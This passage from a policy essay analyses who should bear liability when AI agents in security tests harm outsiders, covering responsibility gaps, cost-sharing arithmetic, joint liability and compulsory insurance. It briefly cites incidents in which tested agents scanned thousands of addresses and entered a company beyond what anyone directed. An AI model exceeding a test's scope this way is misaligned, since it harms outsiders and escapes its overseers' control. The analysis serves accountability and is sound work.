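Matthias's concern is different, because it would arise even if one company did everything. In one of his examples, a lift learns from the traffic in an office building and adjusts its behaviour. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

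Agents seem to fit this description well. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular told a model to scan 9,000 addresses, or could have predicted which company it would enter.

Ramakrishnan's reply to Weil also answers much of Matthias's argument, because releasing a model despite a substantial risk of unpredictable harm can itself be careless. The British judge Lord Reid made the same point in 1951, when he said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan also looked for lawsuits in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had all argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

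The 2026 incidents support this reply, because people can seal a network without predicting what an agent will do on it. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without warning of its dangers. A responsibility gap remains only if everyone took reasonable care and an agent did harm anyway. The question is then who should bear the loss, and Matthias mentions taxation and insurance as ways for society to share it.

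The gap may still affect victims in court, because some people blame the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as lost data and a cloned voice used in a fake kidnapping. About a third gave the AI system some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the blame again among the victim, the AI's user and the company that deployed it.

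In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim, the user or both ended up with a noticeably larger share than before. Some increase was to be expected, because the AI's share had to be reassigned. But in 26 of 95 answers, the victim or user got a larger share than they would have if everyone else's original share had been scaled up in proportion. The participants answered an online survey about invented cases, whereas real jurors would hear evidence and discuss it. Still, the result suggests a risk that a jury would blame a company with a weak password for part of what a developer's agent did.

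### A worked example

An invented example shows how different rules would affect the precautions each party takes. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of costing an outsider $1,000,000. The tester can spend $10,000 checking its network, which cuts the chance to 2%. The developer can spend $8,000 monitoring the test live, which cuts the chance to 4%. Both precautions together cut it to 0.8%.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of the loss | Average loss | Total |
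|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Monitor only | $8,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Check only | $10,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Both | $18,000 | 0.8% | $8,000 | $26,000 |

Under Calabresi's principle, responsibility would fall first on the tester, because the check is the cheapest way to prevent most of the loss. But the best result requires both precautions.

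#### Splitting the loss

If the two companies split any loss equally, the tester will check its network, because the check saves it at least $16,000 on average. The developer then expects to pay 2% of $500,000, or $10,000. Monitoring would reduce that to 0.8% of $500,000, or $4,000. It would therefore save the developer $6,000 but cost it $8,000, so the developer does not monitor.

Economists call this problem free riding, and Holmstrom (1982) studied it in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Each member of a team pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit. The developer's monitor would reduce the average loss by $12,000, but under an equal split the tester gets half of that benefit.

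An unequal split would work in this example if the shares were set precisely. If the developer paid 68% of any loss and the tester 32%, each would save slightly more than its precaution cost. But if the monitor cost $9,000, no split would work, because the developer would have to bear at least 75% of the loss to find monitoring worthwhile and the tester at least 31.25% to find the check worthwhile, which adds up to more than the whole loss. The monitor would still be worth buying, since it prevents $12,000 of loss.

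Holmstrom's solution is for someone outside the team to run a scheme in which the team's payments do not have to add up to the result. Here, a regulator could charge each company the full $1,000,000 after an accident. The developer would then save $12,000 by spending $8,000. Rasmusen warns in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987) that such a scheme does not generally produce the best effort if the members dislike risk. A small tester has good reason to dislike risk if a large penalty would ruin it.

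#### Making the careless party pay

A rule that makes a careless party pay the whole loss also solves the problem in the example, without a regulator. If the tester does its check, a developer that fails to monitor expects to pay 2% of $1,000,000, or $20,000, so it spends the $8,000 on monitoring. If the developer monitors, a tester that skips its check expects to pay 4% of $1,000,000, or $40,000, so it spends the $10,000 on the check. When both are careful, neither has to pay for a loss, and the outsider bears the small remaining risk.

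Suppose the tester has only $50,000. It can lose no more than that, so if it skips the check, it expects to pay 4% of $50,000, or $2,000. Skipping the check saves the tester money but raises the total cost from $26,000 to $48,000. If an accident happens, the tester pays $50,000, the careful developer owes nothing, and the outsider loses the remaining $950,000.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this happens. A company that could owe more than its assets can lose only those assets, so it takes too few precautions. The problem is smaller if the company is liable only when careless, because it can then avoid liability completely by taking care. In the example, the tester would need $250,000 at stake for the check to be worthwhile with the developer monitoring, compared with $312,500 under strict liability.

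Large developers can have the same problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that must choose between a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the smaller risk. A negligence rule could give it a reason, because a court might excuse a developer that had taken more care.

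### Joint responsibility

Under joint responsibility, an outsider can collect the whole loss from any party at fault, as California already allows for economic losses. Suppose an outsider loses $1,000,000, and a jury puts 70% of the blame on a tester that has only $50,000 and 30% on the developer. If each owes only its own share, the outsider receives $350,000. Under joint responsibility, it receives the full amount because the developer must cover what the tester can't pay.

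Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They also tested whether jurors who knew the financial consequences would distort their findings to help a victim. Participants who learned of a rule that made a small change in blame very costly or valuable crossed the critical threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The rule would not help when jurors shift the AI's blame to the victim alone, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers.

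Joint responsibility would not make the poor tester do its check, though. A developer that monitors is not at fault, so it owes nothing however careless the tester was. To change that, the law would have to make the developer responsible for the tester's carelessness too. Even with its monitor running, the developer would then pay, on average, 4% of the $950,000 that the tester could not pay, or $38,000. It would be cheaper to pay the tester $10,000 for the check and confirm that it was done.

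Making the developer answer for everything a tester does gives it a reason to choose careful testers and pay them properly, but also a reason to control them. The developer will want a say over the tester's methods, which would make the tester less independent. It might also share fewer models with AISI, because it would be paying for AISI's mistakes. The rule has little benefit in AISI's case, because the government can compensate outsiders itself.

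Small developers have a fair objection to ordinary joint responsibility. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who is 1% to blame loses $100,000, and a defendant who is also 1% to blame may have to pay the other $99,000. Some American states limit this by requiring only a defendant with most of the blame to pay the other defendants' shares. That protects small developers, but an injured outsider loses whatever a bankrupt tester cannot pay.

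Making developers answer for testers would burden those who publish their models' weights the most. They cannot control who tests the model or how, so the rule would not make any test safer. Ramakrishnan also warns that a liability rule could fail to account for the benefits of open models, such as helping defenders find flaws and letting independent researchers study safety. One solution would be to make developers answer only for private testers they gave access to models with reduced safeguards. That would cover Irregular's tests but not Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3.

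More liability could also discourage developers from looking for problems, because evidence that a company knew about a risk helps the people suing it. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks lawsuits are not enough, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate the risks.

### One lead organisation

Another proposal is to put one organisation in charge and make it answerable to everyone outside. Thompson's account of the Deepwater Horizon disaster shows why this might help. In 2010 an oil rig operated for BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. An official commission found mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and the workers on the rig did not know who was in charge. The US government made BP manage the clean-up and compensate victims while investigators and courts worked out each company's share of the blame.

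The lead organisation in an AI test could similarly warn outsiders, pay for their losses and recover the money from its partners later. The developer would usually be the best lead for a private test, because it has the money and the transcripts. AISI should lead its own tests, since it chooses the task and the network.

Making only the lead organisation pay would be a mistake. If only the tester in the example were liable, the developer would have no financial reason to monitor, and the total cost would be $30,000 instead of $26,000. If only the developer were liable and could not influence the tester, it would rely on its monitor and the total would be $48,000. The lead organisation therefore needs a right to recover money from a careless partner, and the partner needs enough money or insurance to pay.

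The responsible organisation also needs enough power to do the job. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that organisations with formal duties may lack the technical means to monitor or override an agent. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees that if a group ranks options by several criteria, and its procedure has neither a responsibility gap nor fragmentation, one member must be making the decision alone. The result does not apply directly to testing, because a test is not a vote. But a test is hardly independent if the developer has complete authority over the testing of its own model, so some fragmentation is worth accepting.

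Thompson suggests giving named people the job of overseeing how organisations work, and making them answer for failing to fix known weaknesses. These overseers need to be independent and know the organisation well, but the people who know it best often have close ties to it. Before the oil spill, a single US agency both promoted and regulated drilling, and the government later split it up. A developer that leads a test shortly before a release has a similar conflict of interest, so someone whose job does not depend on the release date should be able to stop the test.

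A regulator could be the overseer or run the kind of penalty scheme Holmstrom described, but it would need enough skilled staff. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU's AI Office pays senior technical staff about $52,000 to $109,000, while METR pays its technical staff $200,000 to $340,000.

### Compulsory insurance

Testers with few assets are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the tester with $50,000 bought $1,000,000 of cover, 95% of the premium would pay for losses it could never have paid itself. The law could require testers to buy cover, as many places do for drivers.

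*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. Suppose the tester is strictly liable and the developer is monitoring. If the insurer can confirm that the tester checked its network, a fair premium for $1,000,000 of cover is 0.8%, or $8,000. Without the check, it is 4%, or $40,000. The tester therefore saves $32,000 on its premium by spending $10,000 on the check, and the outsider receives full compensation.

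If the insurer cannot tell whether a tester did the check, it has to charge every tester the same premium. A fully insured tester then has no financial reason to do the check, and the insurer will set the premium on that assumption. Shavell found that in this case, instead of requiring insurance, it can be better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, which they would lose in an accident.

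A network check is fairly easy to verify, because the tester can send the insurer a dated record of it. Other precautions are harder to judge, such as a monitor meant to notice when an agent goes out of scope. Insurers also have few past accidents to base their risk estimates on, so early premiums may be too high or too low.

The cost would fall hardest on small testers. With the check and the insurance, each test in the example costs the tester $18,000 before it pays its staff. Shavell warns that such requirements can exclude people who cannot afford the premium, even though their work does more good than harm. A small non-profit that finds dangerous flaws could be excluded this way, which would also leave developers with fewer independent testers to choose from.

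Requiring less cover would reduce this problem. With $300,000 of cover, the tester's premium would be $2,400 if it did the check and $12,000 if it did not. That saving, together with the lower risk to its own money, is just enough to make the check worthwhile. But after an accident the outsider could still be about $650,000 short. When a developer commissions the tests, it would be fairer for it to pay for full cover, since it needs the results and can afford the premium.

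Nobody commissions the tests that independent researchers run on open models, so the insurance requirement should depend on how dangerous the test is. It could apply only to hacking tests run with internet access or without a recent check that the network is closed. A university group that downloads a model and tests it on a network recently confirmed to be closed would then need no insurance, and testers would have another reason to keep their networks closed.
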